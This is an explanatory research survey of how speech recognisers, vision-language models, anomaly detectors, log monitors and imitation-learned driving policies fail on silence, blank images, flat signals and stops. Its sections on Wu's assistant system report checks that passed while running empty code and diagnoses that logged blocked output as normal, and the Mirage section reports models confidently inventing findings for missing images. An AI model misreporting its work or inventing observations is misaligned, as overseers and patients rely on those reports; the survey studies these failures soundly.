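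The rate of invented text was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. Speakers with aphasia also paused more, with no detectable voice in 41% of their recording time, compared with 15% for the control group. In a regression that also included word count, aphasia and the speakers' backgrounds, going from 15% to 41% without voice raised the odds of invented text by roughly 28%, a modest effect. Segments with more words also had higher odds, so quiet was only part of the cause.

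Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 segments through speech recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two other companies and found no comparable invented text. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, which biases the comparison in favour of the other systems. By December 2023, after an update, Whisper invented text in only 12 of the segments.

Recordings without any speech isolate the problem better. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) collected 301,317 of them, mostly everyday sounds, with some artificial noise and pure silence. Whisper output words or numbers for 40.3% of the recordings. "Thank you" made up about a quarter of this output and "thanks for watching" a tenth. Whisper also produced subtitle credits for a volunteer translation community, presumably because it learned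 them from video captions in its training data.

The sound had little influence on which words appeared. The team cut or repeated 200 sounds to last 1, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Whisper output text for 52.1% of them at 1 second, 11.6% at 10, 27.4% at 20 and 62.3% at 30. When it did, the text matched its output for the original sound in less than a third of cases. This would be expected if the words come from the learned prior, although the prior alone doesn't explain why Whisper produced text least often at 10 seconds.

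### The attention heads involved

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of Whisper responsible for these errors. Whisper's decoder writes the text, and each of its layers has 20 self-attention heads that determine how it uses what it has written so far. The team ran Whisper on 8,732 clips of city sounds, each up to four seconds long, and counted any output as an error. The error rate was 99.97%, and more than half of the clips produced the single word "so". Barański and colleagues found a lower rate, 40.3%, for the same version of Whisper, partly because they ignored punctuation. They also used different sounds and probably more of Whisper's built-in safeguards.

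Wang and colleagues then disabled the heads one position at a time, across all layers. Disabling heads 1, 6 and 11 together reduced the rate to 24.10%. But disabling a fourth raised it to 28.91%, and disabling heads 1 and 11 together reduced it less than disabling head 1 alone, so three quarters of the inventions can't simply be attributed to these three heads.

Retraining the three heads worked better than disabling them. The team trained only those heads, using 105 hours of non-speech audio with empty transcripts. After five passes through the data, the error rate on city sounds was 15.51%, while the word error rate on a standard test of clear English speech rose only from 2.12% to 2.19%. When the team retrained the whole decoder on the same data, the decoder wrote almost nothing over city sounds, but its error rate on real speech was 100%. Every training example had an empty transcript,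 so the decoder could get a perfect training score by ignoring the audio and writing nothing.

The decoder seems not to use information that the rest of the model has. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a simple linear test on Whisper's encoder, the part that processes the sound, can identify the clips that lead to invented text. They cut the rate of invented text on non-speech audio from 86.88% to 27.33% by adjusting the encoder's internal activity while the model ran.

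Recognisers that depend less on the preceding text are also less prone to the problem. Wang and colleagues tested a CTC model, which labels each short slice of audio with a letter, part of a word or a blank. It produced text for only 13.52% of the city sounds. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) bypassed the last encoder block in a CTC recogniser and in another non-Whisper design. Both recognisers produced garbled or repetitive text, and the researchers found no fluent inventions among the 354 outputs they judged. That experiment damaged the models instead of giving them silence, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

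### Voice-activity gating

The usual remedy is voice-activity gating, which leaves the recogniser unchanged. A small separate model finds the stretches that contain speech, and the recogniser receives only those. Barański and colleagues tried this on speech clips with other sounds added before or after.

| Remedy | Clips with detected inventions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.3% | 104.8% |
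| Whisper's own setting for skipping silence | 14.6% | 39.8% |
| Gating with the WebRTC detector | 12.5% | 68.3% |
| Gating with the Silero detector | 0.2% | 8.0% |
| Deleting loops and known invented phrases | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| Silero gating plus deletion | 0.0% | 6.5% |

The word error rate can exceed 100% because it counts added words that nobody said. The zeros in the middle column are guaranteed because the test counted the same loops and phrases that the last two remedies delete. The error rates are more meaningful, and they show that a good gate solves most of the problem but a poor one solves much less.

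Even a good gate lets some noise through. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Silero classified only 61% of environmental sounds correctly. A stricter setting would admit less noise but cut more faint speech. Some of the errors remaining in the table may be words lost this way, since Whisper had transcribed the original speech correctly before the team added noise. A strict gate may do the most harm to people who speak faintly or haltingly, including some with aphasia.

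### Speech models in 2026

Whisper is still widely used. Zolkepli reports about 4.6 million downloads a month for one version, and tested that version on 42 recordings of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. It wrote words for 26 of them. It also wrote words for 99.9% of 4,421 real recordings in which a detector found no voice.

Newer recognisers do better but still invent text. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) tested several on noise recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each produced text for 25.2% of the files and FunASR for 29.3%, while the paper's own model, designed for whispered speech, did so for 4.5%. General-purpose models that accept audio have the same weakness. *HalluAudio* (2026) includes an example that asks models what the speaker said in a recording without intelligible speech. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "She asked if I had seen the movie", and another model answered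 "Thank you for watching!" One recording can't show how often this happens, and the question implied that someone was speaking.

A model trained on non-speech audio can learn to write less in general. To counter this, Zolkepli paired non-speech audio with empty transcripts and added 22,845 synthetic recordings of a voice saying the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Zolkepli trained 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training data included these spoken phrases. In 31 pairs, the phrases made the model less likely to write words for recordings without a voice, and in 32 they helped it recognise such phrases when someone said them.

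The model that Zolkepli judged best output words for only one of the 42 room-tone clips and recognised 82.7% of the spoken phrases, up from 69.8% for the original model. But it still output words for 47.8% of the real voice-free recordings. The paired model, trained without the phrases, output words for only 15.0% of those recordings but recognised only 51.1% of the phrases, so in this pair, fewer false transcriptions still came with worse phrase recognition. The model judged best also made more errors than the original on ordinary English and on a test of 58 languages.

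### Blank and missing images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, have a similar problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and sent them without any image. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all released in 2025. On average, they confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time. When the team added instructions that are common in evaluations, most models did so 90 to 100% of the time.

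When Gemini 3 Pro was asked to diagnose missing medical images, 200 times for each of five image types, diagnoses of disease outnumbered normal findings and refusals combined. Melanoma and a severe kind of heart attack were among the common answers. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) suggest that this happens because training datasets mostly include images that show something noteworthy.

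Ahmed and colleagues also explain why training leaves the problem in place. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average loss than the best model that uses it, and the difference is

H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. If the question already gives most of the answer away, the difference is small and training has little reason to favour looking. Asadi and colleagues found that four leading models kept 70 to 80% of their benchmark accuracy when they received no images. *Mirage Probes* (2026) mentions the further possibility that models sometimes bypass images they do receive. In addition, if no training example contains a blank image, the loss doesn't depend on what the model says about one, much as it didn't depend on c in the small network.

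To test this, Ahmed and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on different mixtures of examples. Some examples paired a question with its proper image. Others paired it with a black image, a wrong image of the same type or an unrelated image, and the correct response to these was to decline. The table shows how often the model answered as if it had the right image when it didn't, and how often it declined when it had the right image.

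| Training examples | Black image | Wrong image, same type | Unrelated image | Wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Proper images only | 100.0% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Proper and black | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Proper and both wrong kinds | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Proper images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |

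Training on proper images alone made the model invent details more often when the image was black or wrong, even though it improved accuracy on proper images. Adding black images to the training stopped the model from inventing details about them and caused no wrongful refusals, but it didn't help with wrong images. Adding wrong images, which are harder to tell from proper ones, did make the model refuse questions it should have answered. Training the model to decline unanswerable questions barely helped, so it needed examples with black or wrong images.

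The original model did worst on black images, but the scoring accounts for some of that. A model given a wrong image could avoid an error by describing what the image showed, but with a black image it had to point out the problem. The automatic judge also tended to count more inventions than human annotators did.

The black images in the test were just like those in training, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the model would handle a nearly dark street or a camera facing a plain wall. The team also blurred proper images. The model trained on all four kinds then declined increasingly often, from 22.2% to 74.8% of questions, although its training included no blurred images as examples of when to decline.

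## Anomaly detectors and signals that go flat

An anomaly detector is a program that learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when new data differ. The operators of a delivery robot might use one because they can't watch every sensor. In quiet conditions, it can fail in two opposite ways. It may raise no alarm when a sensor dies, because a dead signal is simpler than a normal one, or it may raise alarms over tiny fluctuations while the robot is parked.

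### Reconstruction error

Many detectors use an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a few numbers (the bottleneck) and then rebuilds the input from them. Developers train it on normal data so that the rebuilt version comes as close as possible to the original. The difference that remains is the reconstruction error. For an input x made up of n numbers and its rebuilt version x̂, it is usually

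E(x) = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

The bottleneck can encode only the main regularities of normal data. Developers therefore expect the network to reconstruct unusual inputs poorly, and they set the alarm to go off when the reconstruction error E(x) exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the robot measures the speeds of its left and right wheels, which are nearly equal when it drives straight. A minimal autoencoder could store only the average of the two speeds and output that average for both wheels.

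| Situation | Speeds (m/s) | Rebuilt speeds | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 1.0 and 1.1 | 1.05 and 1.05 | 0.0025 |
| Right sensor failing | 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.16 |
| Both sensors dead | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Both sensors far too high | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.01 would catch the single failing sensor. But the error is lower when both sensors are dead than in normal driving, so no error threshold could separate those two conditions.

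Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that any fully trained linear autoencoder, which only multiplies and adds, perfectly reconstructs some inputs arbitrarily far from its training data. Their experiments with nonlinear networks on tabular data and images produced similar failures.

### Simple jets among complex ones

The best test of whether autoencoders miss simple anomalies comes from particle physics. Collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce jets, which are narrow sprays of particles, and physicists want to flag jets that no known process explains. Finke, Krämer and colleagues (2021) used simulations of two familiar kinds of jet in *Autoencoders for unsupervised anomaly detection in high energy physics*. QCD jets come from light quarks or gluons and usually have one bright centre. Top jets come from the decay of a top quark and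 are more complex, tending to have three prongs.

The team turned each jet into a 40-by-40-pixel picture and trained autoencoders with a 32-number bottleneck on 100,000 pictures of one kind of jet. Networks trained on QCD jets flagged top jets with an AUROC of 0.912. Networks trained on top jets flagged QCD jets with an AUROC of 0.365, which is worse than guessing, because they usually rebuilt the unfamiliar QCD jets better than the top jets.

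Squared error explains much of this result. A few bright pixels dominate the error early in training, so the network concentrates on them. In one example that the team followed, the network rebuilt the four brightest pixels very well after about 100 passes through the data but still ignored most of the dimmer ones. QCD jets have fewer lit pixels, so there is less to get wrong. They were also easier to rebuild than top jets with the same number of lit pixels. Finke and colleagues call this a complexity bias. (It resembles the tendency of image models to assign high likelihoods to plain pictures.)

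The networks trained on top jets reconstructed top jets better, and QCD jets worse, than the networks trained on QCD jets did, but this effect of training was too small to overcome the bias. When the networks were trained on QCD jets and used to detect top jets, the bias and the training both helped, so the AUROC of 0.912 was little evidence of how well the method would find other anomalies.

Finke and colleagues then brightened the dim pixels so that these pixels would influence the networks more. The table gives AUROCs averaged over four networks.

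| Change to pixel brightness | Top jets among QCD jets | QCD jets among top jets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.912 | 0.365 |
| Square root | 0.919 | 0.566 |
| Logarithm | 0.840 | 0.662 |
| Fourth root | 0.744 | 0.686 |
| All lit pixels equal | 0.404 | 0.704 |

Stronger brightening made simple anomalies easier to find and complex ones harder. When all lit pixels were equally bright, the bias had reversed. None of these networks found QCD jets better than a rule that counts lit pixels and flags pictures with few of them, so the networks had probably learned little about the structure of top jets.

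### The normalised autoencoder

Ordinary training lowers the error on normal data but does nothing to keep it high elsewhere. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, added this missing pressure by turning the error into a probability density:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)/T) / Ω.

T is a constant, and Ω is the total of exp(−E(x)/T) over all possible inputs, which makes the density add up to 1. The network can therefore give normal data a high density only by giving other inputs a low one.

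Computing Ω directly is impractical, so each training step uses samples. A random search starts from pictures that the decoder (the half of the network that does the rebuilding) can produce, and looks for inputs that the network currently rebuilds well. Training then lowers the error on real data and raises it on the inputs the search found. These often include simple pictures, because decoders produce them easily.

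Yoon and colleagues trained an ordinary autoencoder and a normalised one on the CIFAR-10 photographs. For plain grey pictures, the ordinary one had an AUROC of 0.006, so it nearly always ranked them as more normal than the photographs. The normalised one reached 0.963. For house numbers, the ordinary one had an AUROC of 0.175 and the normalised one 0.920. The team had chosen the settings using handwritten digits as practice anomalies, which may have helped because digits are also simple pictures.

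The method also works on jets. In *A Normalized Autoencoder for LHC Triggers*, Dillon, Favaro and colleagues (2022) raised the AUROC for detecting QCD jets among top jets from 0.579 to 0.89, and for detecting top jets among QCD jets from 0.875 to 0.91. Their ordinary autoencoder scored 0.579 on the first task, higher than the 0.365 in the earlier study, because it had a different design, with only three numbers in the bottleneck. The normalised network still could not distinguish some QCD jets from top jets. Training on top jets was unstable and sometimes collapsed, so the team had to select a version of the network from before the collapse.

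CMS, one of the collider's large experiments, already uses two autoencoders to help decide in real time which collisions to keep. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) reports that the normalised autoencoder can still end up rebuilding anomalies well. The paper proposes a successor trained to reduce the Wasserstein distance between real data and the network's own samples, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other. CMS found that this network trained stably and recognised a wide range of simulated dark-matter jets that an ordinary autoencoder missed.

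### Sensors stuck at one value

A detector for a single sensor usually works on windows, such as 100 consecutive readings. If the windows start at arbitrary moments, the average window μ is flat, because each position in it has the same average reading. A linear autoencoder rebuilds a window x as

x̂ = μ + (x − μ)VVᵀ,

where the columns of V are the directions in which normal windows vary most. When the sensor freezes at its average value, x equals μ and the error is exactly zero.

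The network may also miss a signal that freezes at another value. The difference x − μ is then the same number repeated 100 times. If the signal's level drifts from one normal window to the next, as a battery's temperature does, V will include this constant shift, or something close to it. The network will then rebuild the readings of a thermometer stuck at 35 degrees almost perfectly. It may even rebuild them better than the readings of a working thermometer, which contain random noise that the network can't compress.

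This conclusion follows from Bouman and Heskes's algebra, but they did not study stuck sensors. The normalised autoencoder might not solve the problem either. Yoon and colleagues show that its linear version amounts to a Gaussian, which has its highest density at the mean. This version would flag wheel speeds of 50 metres per second, but it would score a sensor stuck at its average as the most normal input possible.

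A much simpler rule can catch a frozen sensor. It raises an alarm when the readings vary less than the sensor's usual noise. This would fail for a thermometer that reports whole degrees, since a healthy one may repeat the same reading for an hour. A parked robot's motion sensor should also give almost flat readings, so the detector needs other information, such as whether the wheels are turning.

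### Logs that stop

Many monitoring programs scan each new log entry for signs of trouble, so a job that writes no entries can't trigger an alarm. To detect this failure, the monitor has to compare the number of entries with the number expected. Suppose a robot normally logs an average of six events an hour at random times. The probability of it logging none in two hours is e⁻¹², or about 1 in 160,000, so such a gap should trigger an alarm.

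In *When Errors Become Narratives*, Wu (2026) documents 22 failures that automatic checks missed in a personal-assistant system that was built on language models and ran about 40 scheduled jobs. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days. One new job passed its tests but never ran because nobody had added it to the scheduler, so it left no log to scan. A watchdog script meant to monitor other jobs crashed and stayed down for seven days because nothing monitored it.

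The 60-day failure was a backup that the operating system was blocking. The operating system also blocked several of the tools used to investigate, and the diagnosis recorded their empty output as normal. In another case, 67 checks ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time.

People noticed about 70% of these failures by reading what the system sent them. That figure doesn't measure how often automatic monitoring fails in general, because Wu included only incidents that the monitoring had missed. The system also had only one operator, who classified the failures with the help of an AI model.

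Wu's remedies check that expected signals and jobs are present, as well as checking for errors. The watchdog now updates a "heartbeat" file, and a separate job raises an alarm if the file gets too old. Another program compares the list of jobs that should exist with those actually scheduled. The diagnostic tools now record "access denied" separately from "nothing found". Wu also breaks things on purpose to make sure each new check goes off. Wu's review of the first 15 incidents found that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of them. The checks added afterwards would at least partly prevent 13 from recurring.

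*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested rules that check for missing entries in the logs of agents that extract figures from technical datasheets. The researchers planted 50 faulty runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right figure but skipped either the document search or the cross-check. Scoring the answers caught none of these runs, while the rules caught all 50. The researchers acknowledge that the perfect score was guaranteed, because they had disabled exactly the steps that the rules check for. The result shows that a missing entry can be easy to detect once someone has written a rule for it, but it doesn't show how many omissions nobody has thought to write a rule for.

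A gap in a log doesn't always mean that nothing happened. *SherAgent* (2026), a paper on investigating computer attacks, lists three possible causes: over-aggressive filtering, devices whose logs nobody collected, and intruders who deleted the evidence.

### How rescaling enlarges noise

Before comparing windows, many programs rescale each one to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This lets them compare shapes regardless of level or amplitude. For a window with mean μ and standard deviation σ, each reading x becomes (x − μ)/σ.

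Suppose the robot's motion sensor has noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. On rough pavement, real movement adds variation of 0.1, so rescaling multiplies the readings by about 10 and the noise grows to about 0.1. When the robot is parked, the readings contain only noise, and rescaling multiplies them by 100. The noise then grows to 1, about as large as the rescaled movement was on rough pavement.

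De Paepe, Janssens and Van Hoecke (2019), in *Eliminating Noise in the Matrix Profile*, calculated what this does to distances. If two windows of m readings contain the same underlying signal with variance σ_S², plus independent noise with variance σ_N², the expected squared distance between them after rescaling is about

(2m + 2) × σ_N² / (σ_S² + σ_N²).

On rough pavement, with m = 100, this is 202/101 = 2, so two recordings of the same bumps are √2, or about 1.4, apart. For a parked robot, σ_S is 0 and the distance is √202, or about 14.2. Two signals with a correlation of zero would be √200, or about 14.1, apart, so two recordings from a parked robot look about as different as two unrelated signals.

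This causes false alarms in the matrix profile, a common tool for finding anomalies in a time series. For each window of the series, it records the distance to the most similar window elsewhere, and the windows with the largest distances count as anomalies. De Paepe and colleagues took a smooth wave and raised ten consecutive readings on one of its slopes. Without noise, the matrix profile identified the altered stretch. After they added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, its top six anomalies were all on the flat parts of the wave. Even noise of 0.02 sometimes pushed the real anomaly out of first place.

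Their correction subtracts the expected effect of noise from the squared distance D²:

corrected D² = D² − (2m + 2) × σ_N² / max(σ_X, σ_Y)²,

where σ_X and σ_Y are the standard deviations of the two windows before rescaling. For two flat windows, this brings the distance down to about zero, while the distances between eventful windows hardly change.

The team tested the correction on 17 records of computer activity, such as processor load, from the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark. They allowed up to ten wrong guesses per record. The corrected method found 28 of the 30 anomalies, up from 24, and wrong guesses fell from 80 to 56. It did better on six records and worse on two. One of the two began with a noisy stretch and later became calmer. The program had estimated the noise from the start of the record, so it subtracted too much and treated every later window as a perfect match.

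The correction can therefore cause the opposite failure, and so can the simpler remedy of ignoring flat windows. De Paepe and colleagues warn that ignoring them is useless when flatness is itself the anomaly. A frozen sensor's readings have a standard deviation of zero, so the rescaling would divide by zero, and programmers have to handle that case separately. If they treat all frozen windows as identical, the windows in a long frozen stretch will match each other perfectly, and the matrix profile will rate most of the stretch as normal.

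### The base rate

False alarms can also outnumber real ones when the detector works equally well in all conditions. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied Bayes' rule to programs that look for break-ins on computer networks. For a robot's detector, the share of alarms that are real is

P(fault | alarm) = P(fault) × d / [P(fault) × d + (1 − P(fault)) × f],

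where d is the share of faulty windows that trigger an alarm and f is the share of healthy windows that do.

Suppose that a detector flags 99% of faulty windows (d) and 0.1% of healthy ones (f). If one window in 1,000 is faulty, then 100,000 windows include 100 faulty ones and 99,900 healthy ones. The detector raises 99 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about half of the alarms are real. If only one window in 100,000 is faulty, it raises about one real alarm for every 100 false ones, so about 1% are real.

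With ten-second windows, a robot produces 8,640 windows a day. In the second case, its operators would get eight or nine false alarms a day from each robot and a real one about every twelve days. (Automatic brakes on mostly empty roads face the same arithmetic.)

Raising the detection rate d hardly helps, because even at 100%, only about 1% of alarms would be real. To make half of the alarms real, the developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate f a hundredfold, to 0.001%. Rescaling makes this harder because it can raise f during calm stretches, which supply most of the windows.

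Axelsson's example was a small computer network with two break-ins among 100,000 events a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system long before 98% of its alarms were false. They may then ignore the alarm when a sensor really does fail.

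### Quiet anomalies in benchmarks

Some image tests include very simple anomalies, such as the plain grey pictures that Yoon and colleagues used. There is little evidence for time series. De Paepe and colleagues chose their 17 records because no other collection in the Numenta benchmark had many flat, noisy series, and they note that earlier work on the matrix profile had mostly avoided such data. A record with many flat stretches may not contain a flat anomaly, and they don't report how many of the 17 records contain one.

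Finke and colleagues recommend swapping the normal and anomalous data in any test, which would at least reveal a bias towards complex anomalies. Testers could also freeze part of a normal recording, or delete part of a log, and check whether the detector flags the change.

Records of real incidents can't easily fill the gap. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that 19 of 36 public AI incidents set off no monitoring alert, and people discovered them through audits, manual reviews or complaints. Such "silent" failures need not involve quiet data, since a busy system can also fail without an alert. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the software that runs language models, argues that bug trackers and incident reports under-represent silent failures because nothing flags them. The catalogue itself contains only two silent failures, and a benchmark assembled from such reports would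 probably also contain few.

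## Imitating policies that learn to stay still

A delivery robot can stop even when all its sensors work, because it learned to stand still from its training recordings. The risk is greatest in behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy recorded actions one moment at a time.

### A rule that is nearly always right

Behaviour cloning starts from pairs of an observation oᵢ and the action aᵢ that the expert took. Training looks for the policy π that minimises

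Σ ℓ(π(oᵢ), aᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the recorded one. During training, the policy's actions have no effect on the next observation. In use they do.

Take a car that stops at traffic lights and records 1,000 frames:

| Car in this frame | Stopped in the next frame | Moving in the next frame |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 97 | 3 |
| Moving | 3 | 897 |

A policy that receives the car's speed can be right in 994 of the 1,000 frames, including 97 of the 100 stopped frames, by continuing what the car is already doing. But once the car has stopped, this rule outputs "stay", so the car is still stopped in the next frame and never moves again, a failure called the inertia problem.

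A policy that also watched the traffic light would get the other three stopped frames right, but this would lower the loss so little that training barely favours it. Changing the loss doesn't help much either. If the throttle is 0 in 97 of the stopped frames and 1 in the other three, a policy that sees only the speed minimises the absolute error by outputting the median, 0, and the squared error by outputting the mean, 0.03, which may be too little to move the car.

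Recording at a higher frame rate makes the shortcut more accurate. At ten frames a second, the figures in the table correspond to stops of about 3.3 seconds. At twenty frames a second, each stop would fill twice as many frames but still end only once, so predicting "stay" would be right 98.5% of the time.

### The NoCrash benchmark

Codevilla and colleagues found the inertia problem in CARLA, a driving simulator (*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, 2019). They trained policies to imitate a program that knew the exact position of every car and pedestrian. They kept 100 hours of the program's driving, all from one town, and trained most of their policies on ten of those hours. Each policy received one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". Their recordings included stops at red lights, unlike the data for an earlier version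 of the policy.

Their benchmark, NoCrash, has 25 routes, which the car drives in an empty town, in regular traffic and in dense traffic. A run succeeds if the car reaches its goal in time without a collision. The table shows success rates with and without speed prediction, the team's remedy for inertia.

| Traffic | Training town and weather, without | With | New town and weather, without | With |
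|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 92% | 97% | 66% | 90% |
| Regular | 72% | 83% | 54% | 56% |
| Dense | 28% | 42% | 13% | 24% |

With speed prediction, the network also has to estimate the car's current speed from the image. This pushes it to pick up visual cues such as a clear road or a green light, so it relies less on the speed reading. The largest gain was in the empty town under new conditions. Some inertia failures remained, and the team doesn't say how much of the gain came from reducing them.

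Codevilla and colleagues counted a failure as inertia if the car stood still, without using the throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. Such failures became more common as the training data grew. In the new town with new weather, a policy trained on ten hours of data succeeded in 91% of empty-town runs and ran out of time in 4%, while one trained on 100 hours succeeded in only 55% and ran out of time in 42%. The extra hours came from the same town, so they added many ordinary stops but little variety. In the new town with familiar weather, however, time-outs on empty roads fell from 13% to 8%.

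### Brake lights and causal confusion

The inertia problem is a case of causal confusion, in which a policy mistakes something that accompanies the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If the camera can see the light, a policy may learn to brake only when it is on. Once the policy is driving, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy may not brake for a pedestrian. A policy that can't see the dashboard has less information but drives better.

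The team reproduced this in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input, for example as a small number in the corner of the screen. All the policies had almost no error on recordings not used in training. But those that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that saw the number played worse even though it predicted the expert's moves better.

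de Haan and colleagues also quote driving results from Wang and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied Whisper). A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that didn't. On the road, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions.

To fix this, they train one network that can act on any subset of its inputs. They then search the 2ⁿ subsets of n inputs for the right one, either by trying out some of the policies or by asking the expert about situations where the policies choose different actions. They report that asking the expert this way took far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method, in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches.

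### Copycat policies

A policy given several frames can infer the previous action from them, even after the speed reading is removed. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls a policy that repeats this action a copycat. At a red light that turns green, a copycat correctly predicts every recorded action except the driver's release of the brake, which is the one that matters.

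Researchers trained policies to imitate experts on six simulated robots, showing them the joint positions at two successive moments. For every robot, the imitator's next action was easier to predict from its previous nine actions than the expert's was. Some policies for Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, never started moving. Copying past actions doesn't always lead to stillness, however. A walking robot kept its knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over.

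To discourage copying, Wen and colleagues added a second network that learns to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, while the policy learns features that make this difficult. The second network also receives the current action, so training doesn't push the policy to discard information it needs to choose that action. Another penalty limits how much information the features carry. The table gives average rewards for four of the robots.

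| Robot | Ordinary cloning, two frames | With the remedy | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| Humanoid | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |

Showing the policy only one frame would also prevent copying, but it removes information about movement, and the policy then scored −38 on Half-Cheetah. The remedy had not yet significantly improved policies that work from images, which matter most for cars.

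### Teaching the reasons for stopping

In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera, Becattini and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to recognise why a car should stop. Its first stage estimates whether the car has to stop for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle. It learns to do this from correct answers supplied by the simulator. The second stage uses these estimates to set the steering, throttle and brake.

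They compared this policy with a one-stage version on NoCrash. In the training town and weather, inertia failures fell from 17% to 1% of runs on empty roads, from 9% to 1% in regular traffic and from 16% to 6% in dense traffic. In new weather, time-outs on empty roads fell from 20% to 4%. (The paper also gives an inertia rate of 40% for the one-stage version there, which can't be right, because only 28% of its runs failed at all.)

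Some of the remaining failures looked like inertia, but the policy had apparently misread the traffic light. Cultrera and colleagues examined 50 runs in which the car was stuck at traffic lights. In 56% of the cases where the light was green, the part of the image that the policy focused on resembled red lights from the training data. A better stop-or-go rule wouldn't correct this kind of error.

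An earlier method, *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), first identifies which inputs cause the expert's actions and then learns from those. It reduced the inertia problem by more than 75% compared with previous methods.

### Whether an empty road makes inertia worse

Cultrera and colleagues argue that a stopped car is most likely to stay stuck in an empty town, where little changes except the traffic light. In traffic, the car in front may drive off and prompt the policy to move. In new weather, their one-stage policy ran out of time more often on empty roads (20%) than in regular (10%) or dense (11%) traffic.

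However, a car that has crashed can no longer get stuck, and collisions ended 57% of the runs in dense traffic but only 8% on empty roads. Among the runs without a collision, 22% timed out on empty roads, 15% in regular traffic and 26% in dense traffic. Similarly, in the new town and weather, the policy that Codevilla and colleagues trained on 100 hours ran out of time in 42% of runs on empty roads and 28% in regular traffic, but among runs without a collision the figures were 43% and 40%. This comparison is crude, since slow traffic can also make cars run out of time. But it gives little reason to think that empty roads cause inertia, and the stops in the training data seem to matter more.

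### Driving models in 2025 and 2026

*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) warns that a fast-moving car that drives "by inertia", relying on its own past motion, may drive straight at an obstacle that appears suddenly. In the paper's design, one component plans a path from the scene, another plans a path mainly from the car's motion, and a third combines the two according to the situation.

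*CausalVAD* (2026) tests for the shortcut by setting the speed input to zero or to 100 metres per second when the car's movement contradicts it. A model that depends on the shortcut would follow the false reading. The paper reports that its own model remained robust.

Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, measured how long eight driving models stood still on the 220 simulated routes of Bench2Drive, a widely used benchmark. UniAD and VAD, two older models, were stationary for 46% and 48% of the time. TFv6, a recent one, was stationary for 20%, about the same as a rule-based driver with full knowledge of the simulation. The study doesn't distinguish inertia from other reasons for getting stuck. (Public reports of stationary robotaxis rarely contain enough detail to do so either.)

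The benchmark rewarded cars for standing still because it scored comfort separately for each second, and a stationary car passes every smoothness test. Across the eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent stationary was 0.97, and UniAD and VAD had the highest comfort scores. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues scored comfort by distance travelled instead, the correlation fell to 0.06.

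### Pauses in robot demonstrations

People who operate a robot arm by remote control often pause to plan the next movement or line up the gripper. In *Diffusion Policy* (2023), some methods produced policies that froze after training on demonstrations with such pauses. The paper's own method predicts a sequence of actions, which can help because the sequence may extend past the end of a pause.

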